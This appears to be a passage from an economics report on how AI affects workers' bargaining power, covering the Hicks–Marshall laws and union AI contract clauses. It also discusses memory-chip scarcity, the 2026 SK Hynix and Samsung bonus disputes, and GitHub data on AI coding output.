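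Workers can gain by bargaining together. Using the numbers from the previous example, suppose ten reviewers each do one task a day. If one leaves, her colleagues work late and save 60 of the 100 that the company would have lost, so a reviewer who bargains alone gets 35. If all ten bargain together, no colleagues are left to cover for them, so the company would get nothing without them and each reviewer gets 65.

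But if AI provides the 60, it keeps running during a strike, so ten reviewers who bargain together still get 35 each. Collective bargaining prevents the employer from relying on the other workers, but the employer can still rely on AI unless the AI cannot work without the strikers or a contract or law forbids its use.

### How many jobs a raise costs

Workers who can win a raise may not want it if too many of them lose their jobs as a result. The four Hicks–Marshall laws, which come from Alfred Marshall and the British economist John Hicks, describe when a raise costs few jobs:

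1. Firms cannot easily replace the workers with other inputs (σ is low).
2. Customers keep buying when the product gets more expensive (η is low).
3. The other inputs are hard to obtain in larger quantities.
4. The workers' pay is a small share of total cost, although this helps only under a condition that Hicks added.

Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, gives the formula behind these laws. For a 1 percent rise in the wage, the percentage of jobs lost is

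(1 − s)σ + sη

where s now stands for labor's share of cost, not AI's. The first term is the substitution effect and the second is the scale effect, which costs jobs here because a raise makes the product more expensive. The formula assumes that firms can buy as much AI as they want at an unchanged price.

The table shows the effects of a 10 percent raise when η is 1.5. The first two rows describe a sector where labor is 60 percent of cost, and the last two describe overseers whose pay is 5 percent of the cost of what they check.

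| Labor's share of cost | σ | Jobs lost | Change in total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 11.4% | −2.5% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 19% | −10.9% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 2.65% | +7.1% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 24.5% | −17% |

The overseers are in the best position when AI is a poor substitute for them and in the worst when it is a good one. Because σ tends to be higher in the long run, both rows can describe the same people at different times. A union that counted job losses in the first year after a raise might find a loss of 2.65 percent and conclude that its members could safely ask for more, while the company was already preparing to automate their work.

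These figures are for a raise across the whole sector. If only one translation company raises pay, its customers can go to a rival, so the η it faces is much higher. With η at 6 instead of 1.5, the loss in the first row grows from 11.4 to 38 percent. This is an argument for sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers all the employers in an industry. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* recommends it, arguing that high union membership is sometimes not enough. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* also recommends industry standard boards to give workers more power over AI.

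#### When a small cost share helps

Marshall thought that workers whose pay is a small part of total cost could demand more, since a raise for them barely changes the price of the product. Hicks showed that this is true only if the elasticity of demand for the product (η) is greater than the elasticity of substitution between labor and other inputs (σ). *The Importance of Being Unimportant* (Peirson 1988) reviews the long and confused debate that followed.

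Rearranging the formula makes the condition visible:

(1 − s)σ + sη = σ + s(η − σ)

When a group of workers gets a raise, the share of its jobs that are lost depends on the group's share of production costs (s), the elasticity of demand for the product (η), and how easily employers can substitute other inputs for the group's labor (σ). A smaller s reduces job losses if η exceeds σ and increases them if σ exceeds η. For example, suppose η is 1.5. With σ at 0.2, a 10 percent raise eliminates 2.65 percent of the group's jobs when s is 5 percent and 9.8 percent when s is 60 percent. With σ at 2.5, the losses are 24.5 percent and 19 percent, respectively.

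This is because a firm needs little extra AI to replace part of a small group. When labor is 5 percent of cost, a firm can replace a tenth of it with about half a percent more AI. When labor is 60 percent of cost, replacing a tenth takes 15 percent more AI. Overseers in a heavily automated firm are a small group by definition. Under this fourth law, which Angrist calls "more like a riddle" than a law, their small share of cost therefore protects them only while σ is low.

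#### Large raises

*The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2006) shows that Hicks's original derivation mistakenly treated labor's share of cost as constant. The share changes with the wage unless σ is 1. If the overseers' pay doubled, their share would rise from 5 to about 8.4 percent with σ at 0.2 and fall below 2 percent with σ at 2.5.

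The formula still works for small raises if s is the share at current prices. For large raises it can give absurd answers, such as overseers with a σ of 2.5 losing 245 percent of their jobs if their pay doubled. An exact calculation with constant σ and η gives 82 percent. Even for the 10 percent raise in the table, the exact loss is about 21 percent, compared with 24.5 percent from the formula. A forecaster should calculate a large raise in small steps and update s at each one, as for large falls in the price of AI.

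#### What scarce compute changes

If computing power is scarce, firms that try to replace workers bid up its price, which makes replacement less attractive. Hicks's full formula allows for this with e, the percentage by which the supply of the other input grows when its price rises by 1 percent. The percentage of jobs lost for each 1 percent raise becomes

[σ(η + e) + s × e × (η − σ)] ÷ [η + e − s(η − σ)]

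In the extreme case where the supply of AI is fixed (e is zero), the sector where labor is 60 percent of cost has a smaller loss from a 10 percent raise. The loss falls from 11.4 to 9.4 percent at a σ of 0.6, and from 19 to 17.9 percent at a σ of 2.5. The effect is larger when customers are less sensitive to price. With η at 0.5 and σ at 2.5, fixing the supply of AI cuts the loss from 13 to 7.4 percent.

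For the overseers with a σ of 2.5, the loss falls only from 24.5 to 24.2 percent, because replacing such a small group takes so little additional AI that its price hardly moves. Scarce compute helps them mainly by making AI expensive in the first place, as in the Nash example, where it raised the wage from 35 to 40.

### The institutional view

The Nash formula takes β as given. Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that economists have paid too much attention to technology and too little to what determines workers' bargaining power. They attribute weak US wage growth since 1979 to political decisions that let unions decline, inflation erode the federal minimum wage, and unemployment stay high for long periods.

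In a competitive model of the labor market, supply and demand determine both wages and employment, so an economist who sees wages fall for some group looks for a change in technology. Bivens and Zipperer think instead that employers have considerable power, even where there are many of them, because changing jobs is hard. A worker who leaves may have to rearrange child care, change health insurance and give up friendships at work. In their view, the same number of jobs is compatible with a range of wages, and institutions determine where pay falls within that range.

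Several facts support them:

- Since World War II, US unemployment has tended to be lower in business cycles with faster productivity growth.
- In the late 1990s, the internet spread quickly and productivity growth accelerated, but very low unemployment brought healthy raises for most workers.
- The pay gap between workers with and without college degrees has hardly changed since 2010, although computers kept spreading through workplaces.
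- Employment of people with only a high school education fell sharply in the US after 2000 but grew in Germany and Britain, which had access to the same technology.

Autor and Salomons estimate that a 1 percent rise in a sector's productivity reduces employment there by about 0.1 percent. The additional income creates almost as many jobs elsewhere, and lower prices for firms that buy the sector's products create nearly twice as many.

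The international comparison is the strongest of these points because it holds technology roughly constant while institutions differ. The business-cycle evidence is weaker, since there have been only about a dozen cycles and policy changed along with technology. All the evidence comes from technologies that gave employers few ways to do without workers. In the Nash formula, f was low, so differences in β and b could explain most differences in pay. Bivens and Zipperer accept that AI could be the first technology to harm most workers, but in 2024 they saw no evidence that it was.

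Their account also explains how technology can lower pay without replacing anyone. An employer can get people to work hard by paying them well enough that they fear losing the job, or by monitoring them closely. If AI makes monitoring cheap, the employer has less reason to pay well. Bivens and Zipperer point to the electronic recorders in long-haul trucks. Trucking companies first installed them to check that drivers rested, and now use them to avoid paying for time when the truck isn't moving. The same devices could prove how long a driver waited, unpaid, to load at a port. Bivens and Zipperer believe the Teamsters, the truckers' union, would have blocked such monitoring in the 1950s, when the union was far stronger.

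The two economists held to this view in a May 2026 webinar, where they described their level of alarm about AI as "pretty low" until someone proves otherwise. The Economic Policy Institute's latest statement is *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders published on November 30, 2026. They argue that workers know best how AI affects their jobs but need unions to win protection. They want Congress to pass bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union.

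#### Early signs in pay

WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026) reports that Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, expects AI to weaken workers' position as more European companies use it. According to an analysis of AI and inflation on the website of the BIS, a bank that serves central banks, AI that makes workers more productive can raise their pay, but how much depends on their bargaining power and on institutions.

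Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, report a pattern that would fit a loss of workers' bargaining power. They compared 321 US occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, with no detectable effect on employment. The wage effect was largest among low earners and not significant among top earners. They conclude that firms are collecting the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

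The evidence is thin because only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed. Zipperer finds the sample too small to be convincing, according to a summary of a September 2026 CNBC report on the Chinese site ifeng. He adds that firms may use the money they save on programmers to pay other workers. Part of the gap would then come from raises elsewhere rather than lower pay in exposed jobs.

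### What unions have won on AI

Some recent union agreements on AI limit the employer's freedom to replace people, which lowers f. Others give workers a say in which AI the employer buys and how people use it, which could raise the value of working with those workers.

The broadest ban on replacement covers only seven workers, at Solid State Books in Washington, D.C. Their three-year contract allows AI to enhance their work but not to replace or displace human labor, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. The union's national staff supplied the wording. A small bookstore probably gives up little by agreeing to it, so the clause is weak evidence of what a union could win from an employer that is ready to automate.

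Eastern Illinois University made a narrower promise in 2026, agreeing not to lay off union-represented staff "as a direct result" of using generative AI, according to the American Federation of Teachers' AI toolkit (AFT 2026). The university could still leave a position empty when someone retires, or cut it for budget reasons that AI made easier to act on. Klarna nearly halved its staff by not replacing people who left, which such a clause would not have prevented.

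Kaiser Permanente chose the second approach. Its 2025 agreement with a group of unions representing 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff gives workers input at every stage, from identifying problems to designing tools and training people to use them. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes the agreement as the first comprehensive one of its kind at a major US healthcare employer. A small group of senior people sets the overall AI strategy, and thousands of frontline teams look for problems that AI could solve. This lets workers influence tools before the company has paid for them, though it does not give them a veto.

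Film and television unions have bargained from a stronger position because they can stop production. The Writers Guild of America's agreement with the studios lets writers use AI as a tool but forbids using it to undermine their claim to credit, as Bivens and Zipperer note. Members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA approved a contract with further AI protections in June 2026, with 91.42 percent of returned ballots in favor, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The studios wanted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one for stability, and the union agreed only after the studios offered enough in return. Their willingness to make concessions for an extra year suggests that they still took the risk of a strike seriously.

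Two Ontario public sector unions, OPSEU and CUPE, have brought AI clauses into contract talks, but an arbitration ruling showed that employers sometimes resist them, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

### Can institutions help once AI is a full replacement?

Of Bivens and Zipperer's three main policies, better unemployment insurance and low unemployment raise b in the Nash formula, and stronger unions raise β. The table applies such changes to the task worth 100.

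| | Wage if the firm gets nothing without the worker | Wage if AI would give the firm 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 65 | 35 |
| Outside option rises from 30 to 38 | 69 | 39 |
| Worker's share of the surplus rises from 50% to 80% | 86 | 38 |
| Both changes | 87.6 | 39.6 |

In the first column, institutions can raise the wage by more than a third. In the second, no combination of the two can raise it above 40, because the firm uses AI at any higher wage.

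If AI improves until it would give the firm 75, the firm will pay the worker at most 25. She can get 30 elsewhere, so there is no surplus left to share. Raising β then has no effect, and raising b only makes agreement less likely. Her potential earnings elsewhere may fall too. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers for whom AI is a perfect substitute earn exactly the price of AI. Their wages fall as more firms adopt it, even if some of them find work building AI systems.

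A contract or law that forbids replacement can still raise her pay. If it prevents the firm from using AI for the task, f drops to zero and the wage returns to 65. The worker gains 35 compared with leaving. The firm keeps 35 instead of the 75 it could have earned with AI, so it loses 40. The rule transfers income to her at a total cost of 5, without making her work more valuable than the alternative. That loss may be justified to protect someone's livelihood, but the transfer lasts only while the rule also binds the firm's competitors. A new company that can offer the same product without the rule can charge less and take the customers.

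Institutions can create a surplus as long as people still add value to what AI produces. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, which includes a case study of Deutsche Telekom, argues that labor standards and collective bargaining push employers to invest in their workers' skills and discretion. If that raises the value of a task done with the worker from 100 to 120, while AI alone would give the firm 75, the surplus is 15 and the wage is 37.50. Once AI is a full replacement in the strict sense, adding a person no longer increases the value of the result, so institutions can't create a surplus this way either.

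Even a strong union can fail to prevent automation that harms everyone, because part of the harm falls outside the firm. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales at other firms. Each firm ignores most of that loss, so together they automate more than is good even for their owners. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers reduces the excess but cannot eliminate it, since neither side bears other firms' losses. An agreement among all firms could take those losses into account, but individual firms would gain by staying out. The paper concludes that the remedy has to directly change each firm's incentive to automate, without depending on voluntary agreement.

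The institutional view is therefore a good guide where AI is a poor or partial substitute for workers, as it was for most of the past that Bivens and Zipperer describe. It becomes a weaker guide as f approaches V − b. When someone asked in the Economic Policy Institute webinar what to do if AI really did devalue labor, the advice shifted from bargaining to ownership, which "has to be redistributed."

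### A checklist for withholding work

A forecaster can turn a forecast of labor demand into a forecast of bargaining power by asking four questions about any group of workers. The table gives the answers for the translation company's three sworn translators, whose signatures the law requires, and for a group of its editors who improve the style of AI drafts.

| Question | Sworn translators | Style editors |
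|---|---|---|
| Who can withhold the work? | All three, if they act together | Staff editors, though freelancers may keep working |
| For how long? | Until their savings run out or the company finds other sworn translators | Until their savings run out, or until customers get used to rougher drafts |
| At what cost to each side? | They lose their pay, and the company cannot deliver any contracts | They lose their pay, and the company loses only customers who insist on good style |
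| Who could replace them? | Other sworn translators, but not software | Freelancers, other staff or better AI |

The sworn translators' salaries are 2 percent of the company's costs, so if its sales roughly equal its costs, it loses about $50 of sales for every dollar of pay they give up in a strike. For the editors, the ratio might be close to one to one. The forecaster should also check whether the law or a contract forbids a strike.

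Whether an employer can replace striking workers depends on when they strike, because the employer can prepare in advance. Suppose a walkout by reviewers would cost a company $20,000 a week, and automated checks that could do their work take eight weeks to set up. A surprise strike can cost the company $160,000 before the checks are ready. If the company starts the setup six weeks before the reviewers' contract expires, a strike at expiry can cost it only $40,000. The most useful facts to collect are therefore the date the contract expires and what the employer has already tested.

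## Identifying who else gains from the boom

When the translation company pays its AI bill, the AI company passes much of the money on to a cloud provider for computing, and the cloud provider pays for chips, memory and electricity. Workers at each of these firms can ask for a share too. To see who can get better terms, a forecaster can follow the payment from firm to firm and ask how fast supply can expand, how many rivals the seller has, and whether anyone can withhold the input. The answers in the table are rough judgments.

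| Seller | How fast can supply expand? | Rivals | Can the seller withhold the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Quickly, if it can get computing | Several, plus open models that anyone can host | Yes, but customers can switch to another model |
| Cloud provider | Over months or years, as data centers open | A few large firms and many small ones | Yes, except from customers with long contracts |
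| Chip maker | Over years, as factories open | Few for the most advanced chips | Yes, until buyers switch to other chips |
| Memory maker | Over years, as factories open | Three large firms | Yes, except for capacity under contract |
| Grid operator | Over years, for large new connections | Often none in its area | Regulators usually limit this |
| Skilled workers at these firms | Over years, where training is long | Workers with the same skills | Yes, by striking, within legal limits |

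The speed of supply determines how much of a boom turns into higher prices. If buyers want D percent more of an input at its current price, the price rises by roughly

D ÷ (e + d) percent

where e is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1 percent, and d is the percentage by which buyers then cut their purchases. Suppose buyers want 20 percent more. If factories are full (e is 0.1) and buyers have few alternatives (d is 0.3), the price rises by about 50 percent. If e is 2 instead, the price rises by only about 9 percent, and most of the boom turns into larger sales.

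### How one bottleneck can take the whole gain

Suppose every buyer would pay up to $100 for a day of computing that costs $50 to supply. The table shows what each supplier receives, depending on which input is scarce.

| | Nothing is scarce | Memory is scarce | Grid connections are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Memory | $10 | $60 | $10 |
| Power and grid connection | $5 | $5 | $55 |
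| Buildings and staff | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Price of a day of computing | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| Buyer's gain | $50 | $0 | $0 |

When nothing is scarce, competition pushes the price down to cost and buyers keep the gain. When memory is scarce, cloud providers bid against each other for it until memory makers collect the whole $50. If new memory factories then open but the grid can't connect more data centers, the $50 goes to whoever already holds a connection. Buyers pay $100 in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from the price of computing who is collecting the gain. Suppliers' profit margins are a better guide. If memory and grid connections are both scarce, their owners have to bargain over the $50.

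### Memory, chips and power in late 2026

Memory has become one of the scarcest inputs. AI servers need DRAM, the working memory of computers, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked DRAM chips placed next to the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and the US company Micron earned 87.6 percent of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The industry's revenue grew by 59.5 percent that quarter, to $154.7 billion. Shipments grew only modestly, so most of the increase came from higher prices.

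Memory makers can charge high prices partly because they have few rivals and partly because capacity is short. Even a tiny firm can charge a high price when every competitor is sold out. The Taiwanese company Winbond has 0.6 percent of the market, yet its revenue grew by 75.8 percent, because it makes older kinds of memory that the large makers no longer have the capacity to supply in full. If factories had spare capacity, the three large makers might well undercut each other.

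In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), a margin of 80 percent. Its margin a year earlier was 47 percent (The Korea Times, 2025, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*). The company expects the memory chip shortage to last through 2030.

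SK Hynix said on its earnings call that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply, and that its DRAM and HBM were in effect sold out through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). These are forecasts from a seller that benefits when buyers fear a shortage. But 14 large customers have signed long-term agreements, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements include deposits, which make the orders more credible.

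Long contracts also limit what a seller can charge. SK Hynix signed such agreements earlier than its competitors, and a Counterpoint Research analyst quoted in ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* gives this as one reason its revenue grew more slowly than theirs. The agreements set a floor and a ceiling around a price negotiated before the latest increases. SK Hynix therefore gave up part of its gain during the boom in exchange for protection against a slump.

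The memory shortage also holds back chip makers. Some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are moving from 12-layer HBM stacks to 8-layer ones to build more AI processors from a limited supply. Computing capacity is also scarce, and the head of Nvidia has said that cloud GPUs were sold out.

Power may constrain the largest cloud providers less than memory does. 董 reports SK Hynix's estimate that these firms have secured more than twice as much power capacity as a year earlier and will raise their investment by more than 60 percent in 2027. The company expects industry-wide DRAM sales to grow by only about 25 percent that year. But firms with power contracts may still lack a working grid connection, and smaller firms may have secured much less power. So the owner of a site that already has a large connection could still have a strong position in local negotiations.

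### AI companies and their customers

SK Hynix's third-quarter operating profit was almost four times Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion. OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion a year implies quarterly revenue of about $12.5 billion, so SK Hynix's profit was about twice the two AI companies' combined revenue. But SK Hynix also sells memory for other uses, and cloud providers order it for data centers that will open later. Much of its profit probably comes from investment in future AI rather than from what customers pay for AI today.

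AI companies have more trouble keeping a gain because their customers can switch. Suppose a draft from the best model is worth $10 to the translation company, and a rival sells a draft worth $8 for $1. The translation company would gain $7 by buying the rival's draft, so the best model's maker can charge at most $3. If the rival improves until its draft is worth $9.50, that maximum falls to $1.50, and the translation company's gain rises to $8.50 even if it never buys from the rival.

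This fits the prices described earlier. A company with a clear lead can charge more for its newest model, but the price of a given level of ability falls quickly as others catch up. AI companies as a group could do better if few of them could afford the computing power needed to compete.

Final customers gain more when firms pass on more of the saving. Suppose the translation company sells 1,000 contracts a month at $100 each, cuts the price to $80, and then sells 1,400. Existing customers save $20 on each of 1,000 contracts, or $20,000. The 400 additional contracts are worth between $80 and $100 each to their buyers, who gain about $10 per contract on average, or $4,000. Together, customers are $24,000 a month better off. If the company had kept the old price, the saving would have gone to its owners.

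Other customers lose from the boom because they need the same scarce inputs. By July 2026, makers of phones and PCs were reaching the limit of what they could pay for memory, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). Samsung makes both memory and phones, so some of its workers were in a business that gained from the higher prices and others were in one that lost.

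### The SK Hynix agreement

In September 2025, SK Hynix agreed to pay employees 10 percent of its annual operating profit as bonuses for the next ten years. The Asia Business Daily's *Union Delegates Approve Agreement on the 4th, Signing Ceremony on the 5th* reports that the deal removed a cap of 1,000 percent of base salary and included a 6 percent raise. Employees were to receive 80 percent of each bonus in the year of the award and the rest over the following two years.

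The formula became far more valuable as memory prices rose. By August 2026, SK Hynix expected a profit of 250 trillion won for the year (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*). Ten percent of that is 25 trillion won, or about 700 million won (roughly $500,000) for each of about 35,000 employees.

Management then proposed paying 60 percent of the bonuses in company shares, but the production workers' unions rejected this by 25 votes (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*). Three weeks later they accepted an equal split between cash and shares, with 57 percent in favor (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). The company may also defer up to 3 percent of wages in a year when it makes a loss. The promise of ten years of cash bonuses had lasted one year, and some employees founded a new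 union in protest.

Shareholders still get much more than the workers. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, four times the expected bonus pool. Some have nevertheless sued the chief executive, arguing that bonuses tied to operating profit need shareholder approval.

### The Samsung dispute of 2026

Samsung's workers compared their bonuses with those at SK Hynix, and many joined a union. Its main union grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The union said SK Hynix had paid bonuses more than three times as large as Samsung's the year before. In terms of the Nash formula, the boom raised memory workers' outside option, because a rival that needed the same skills was paying far more.

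The union wanted a bonus pool of 15 percent of operating profit, an end to the bonus ceiling of half a year's salary, and a contract guaranteeing both. Samsung offered 9 to 10 percent if annual profit exceeded 200 trillion won, and wanted to keep the ceiling (Tolomia, 2026, *South Korea's president is urging Samsung to reach a labor deal*). The ceiling mattered more than the percentage because a worker earning 100 million won a year could receive a bonus of at most 50 million won under it, however large the pool was.

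Nearly 48,000 union members were due to strike for 18 days from May 21, according to RTÉ's *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal* (2026). South Korea's prime minister warned that the damage could reach 100 trillion won if Samsung had to throw away unfinished chips. The union called the government's figures one-sided and pointed out that Samsung had slowed production before for maintenance. At a profit of 300 trillion won, a pool of 15 percent would cost Samsung 15 trillion won a year more than a pool of 10 percent. A strike that did more than 15 percent of the feared damage would have cost it more than that.

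The state limited the workers' ability to stop production. Samsung accounts for almost a quarter of the country's exports, and the labor minister can suspend a strike for 30 days if it threatens the economy. Three days before the walkout, a court ordered part of the workforce to keep working to protect equipment and materials. It said it would fine each of the two main unions 100 million won a day for breaking the order.

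The labor minister joined the talks on May 20. The two sides reached a deal about 90 minutes before the deadline, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*.

#### What the chip workers won

Samsung agreed to pay its chip division a new, uncapped bonus worth 10.5 percent of profit. It also kept the older, capped bonus, which brings the total to an estimated 11.5 to 12 percent of operating profit, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Pay Semiconductor Special Bonuses for 10 Years* (2026). Samsung pays the new bonus in its own shares. Employees can sell a third of them immediately, another third after one year and the rest after two.

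The payments depend on the chip division earning a profit of more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028 and 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035, according to Human Resources Online's *Samsung Electronics union calls off planned 18-day strike* (2026). Financial News gives thresholds of 20 and 10 trillion won, but the higher figures are more plausible because Samsung's earlier offer also used 200 trillion won.

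The whole chip division shares 40 percent of the pool, and the other 60 percent goes to profitable business units. Memory was the only profitable chip unit in early 2026, so its staff get most of that 60 percent. If the division earns 300 trillion won, the pool is 31.5 trillion, and the 40 percent share gives each of about 78,000 people roughly 162 million won. The table uses estimates The Investor published in June.

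| Samsung employees | Their unit's results | Expected special bonus per person |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Large profit | 567 million won ($367,000) |
| Other chips (foundry and chip design) | Loss | 162 million won |
| Phones, televisions and appliances | Small and falling profit | 6 million won |

Other estimates put memory workers' bonuses as high as 600 million won (about $400,000), a hundred times what phone and appliance workers get. Sobhan (2026), in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, gives about $370,000 for each of the 78,000 people the deal covers. Paying everyone that much would cost $29 billion, but the pool is only about $21 billion, so the figure can apply only to memory workers. The bonus amounts are still forecasts, because Samsung won't pay them until early 2027.

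#### Why their colleagues got so little

Phone and appliance workers had no scarce product to withhold, and high memory prices hurt their division. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* that the division's operating profit fell from 8 trillion won in the first half of 2025 to 2.1 trillion a year later, while the chip division earned 142.9 trillion. The device workers say that Samsung is penalizing them for a business structure they have little control over, and that their division's profits used to pay for investment in chips. One of their unions now wants 1,000 Samsung shares for each device employee, which would cost more than 12 trillion won. The head of the division has effectively refused.

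Scarcity alone doesn't explain who gained. Workers at the loss-making chip units will receive about 27 times as much as device workers, even though customers need those units' products less than they need memory. These workers belonged to the division that threatened to strike, and the union had argued that everyone in it should get an equal share. A forecaster should therefore find out which groups bargain together as well as which product is scarce.

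The settlement passed with 73.7 percent of the vote, according to Digital Today, but only 21.1 percent of voters in the National Samsung Electronics Union, which has more device workers, supported it. The main union soon lost many members. Kim (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics' largest union loses majority status as 18,000 members quit* that by June 4 it had 58,270 members, below the 64,440 it needed to represent a majority of Samsung's employees. It had gained majority status only in April, and when it lost that status, it also lost the right to appoint members of the labor committee directly. Most of those who left apparently joined rival unions.

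The main union had 53,595 members on December 1, and Donghaeng, a union of mostly device workers, had 31,235 (박, 2026, *삼성전자 '성과급 통합' 놓고 노조 온도차…전삼노 찬성·동행 보류*). The National Samsung Electronics Union has since voted to reject the bonus clause and prepare a legal challenge (박, 2026, *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효*). A court has already dismissed a similar attempt by Donghaeng. The chip workers' union plans to negotiate alone in 2027, which could make it harder for chip and device workers to threaten a strike together.

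### How the claims spread to other industries

Unions elsewhere in South Korea soon asked for similar terms. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) describes several cases:

- Hyundai Motor's assembly workers held a three-day partial strike in July, seeking up to 30 percent of consolidated profit.
- Unions at the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the telecom company LG Uplus asked for at least 30 percent of operating profit.
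- Thousands of employees of the messaging company Kakao went on strike for the first time, for up to 15 percent.

Samsung's deal gave these unions a precedent to cite, but it did not make their employers' products scarce. Kakao's users can switch to another messaging app more easily than a cloud provider can find more memory chips. The unions' demands are therefore weak evidence that bargaining power has spread, and the settlements they eventually reach will be better evidence.

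Hyundai's workers also want protection from replacement. Their union has said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement," and it wants job guarantees before the company uses Atlas, a humanoid robot. These guarantees could matter more to workers than a share of profit, since they would no longer get a bonus if they lost their jobs.

### How long scarcity gains last

#### New supply and substitutes

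High prices encourage firms to add capacity. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that all three large memory makers are doing so and have new factories on the way, although TrendForce still expected demand to outgrow supply in 2027. New entrants also gain. The Chinese memory maker CXMT nearly doubled its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and its market share rose from 7.6 to 9.5 percent. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis* (2026) notes that CXMT now earns more from server memory than from phone memory.

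Buyers also learn to use less memory, and some now choose smaller modules to stay within their budgets. The move from 12 to 8 layers of HBM has a similar purpose, though SK Hynix expects each layer to hold more, which would offset much of the reduction. Chip makers also face pressure when a cloud provider designs its own processors or rewrites its software to run on a competitor's.

A rough calculation shows how long a shortage might last. If buyers want R times the available supply, supply grows by g a year and the quantity buyers want grows by h, the gap closes after

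ln(R) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h)) years

If R is 2, as SK Hynix describes its own orders, and h is 25 percent, the gap closes in about four years if supply grows by 50 percent a year and in about six if it grows by 40 percent. If an AI slump cut R to 1.2, supply growth of 50 percent a year would close the gap in one year. The starting value of R may also be too high, because buyers who fear a shortage sometimes order more than they need.

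#### Falling demand

Profits can fall much faster than sales. SK Hynix's costs in the third quarter were about 21 trillion won. If memory prices halved while costs and volumes stayed the same, its revenue would fall to 52 trillion won and its operating profit would fall 63 percent, to 31 trillion. If profit stayed at that level for a full year, an expected bonus of 700 million won would shrink to about 260 million. Long-term agreements with a price floor would soften the fall.

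Samsung's formula is harsher near its threshold. The special bonus pool is 21 trillion won if chip profit is just above 200 trillion won, but zero if it is just below. Kim Dae-jong, a business professor at Sejong University whom Lee quotes, thinks the chip business could enter a downturn in about five years. He notes that the device division helped it through earlier losses.

#### Automation of the scarce work

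Chip workers could also become easier to replace, and the bonus formulas affect the incentive to replace them. An ordinary raise increases what an employer saves by automating a job. But Samsung's and SK Hynix's bonus pools depend on profit, not on the number of employees. If Samsung automated a tenth of its chip jobs, it would save those salaries but not the bonuses, because the remaining workers would divide the same pool or a slightly larger one. The formula therefore gives the company little extra reason to automate, but it gives workers who expect to stay a financial reason to accept a smaller workforce.

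## Testing the forecast on software work and the wider labor market

Software is a good test of the forecast because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record most of what they do. Programmers save their work in small bundles called commits. They group commits into pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the main program. A release is a version that users can install, and is the closest of the three to a finished product.

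### Where the extra code went

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete tasks alone. The table adds up the effects of all three.

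| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. The explanation in the paper is that people still had to assemble, review and release the code. In its model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort:

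growth at this stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

A is growth at the previous stage, θ (theta) is the weight of that stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and human effort. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best fit the autocomplete data. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3, and for that increase the model predicts 9 percent more releases, close to the 10 percent observed. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if human effort in the later stages stayed the same.

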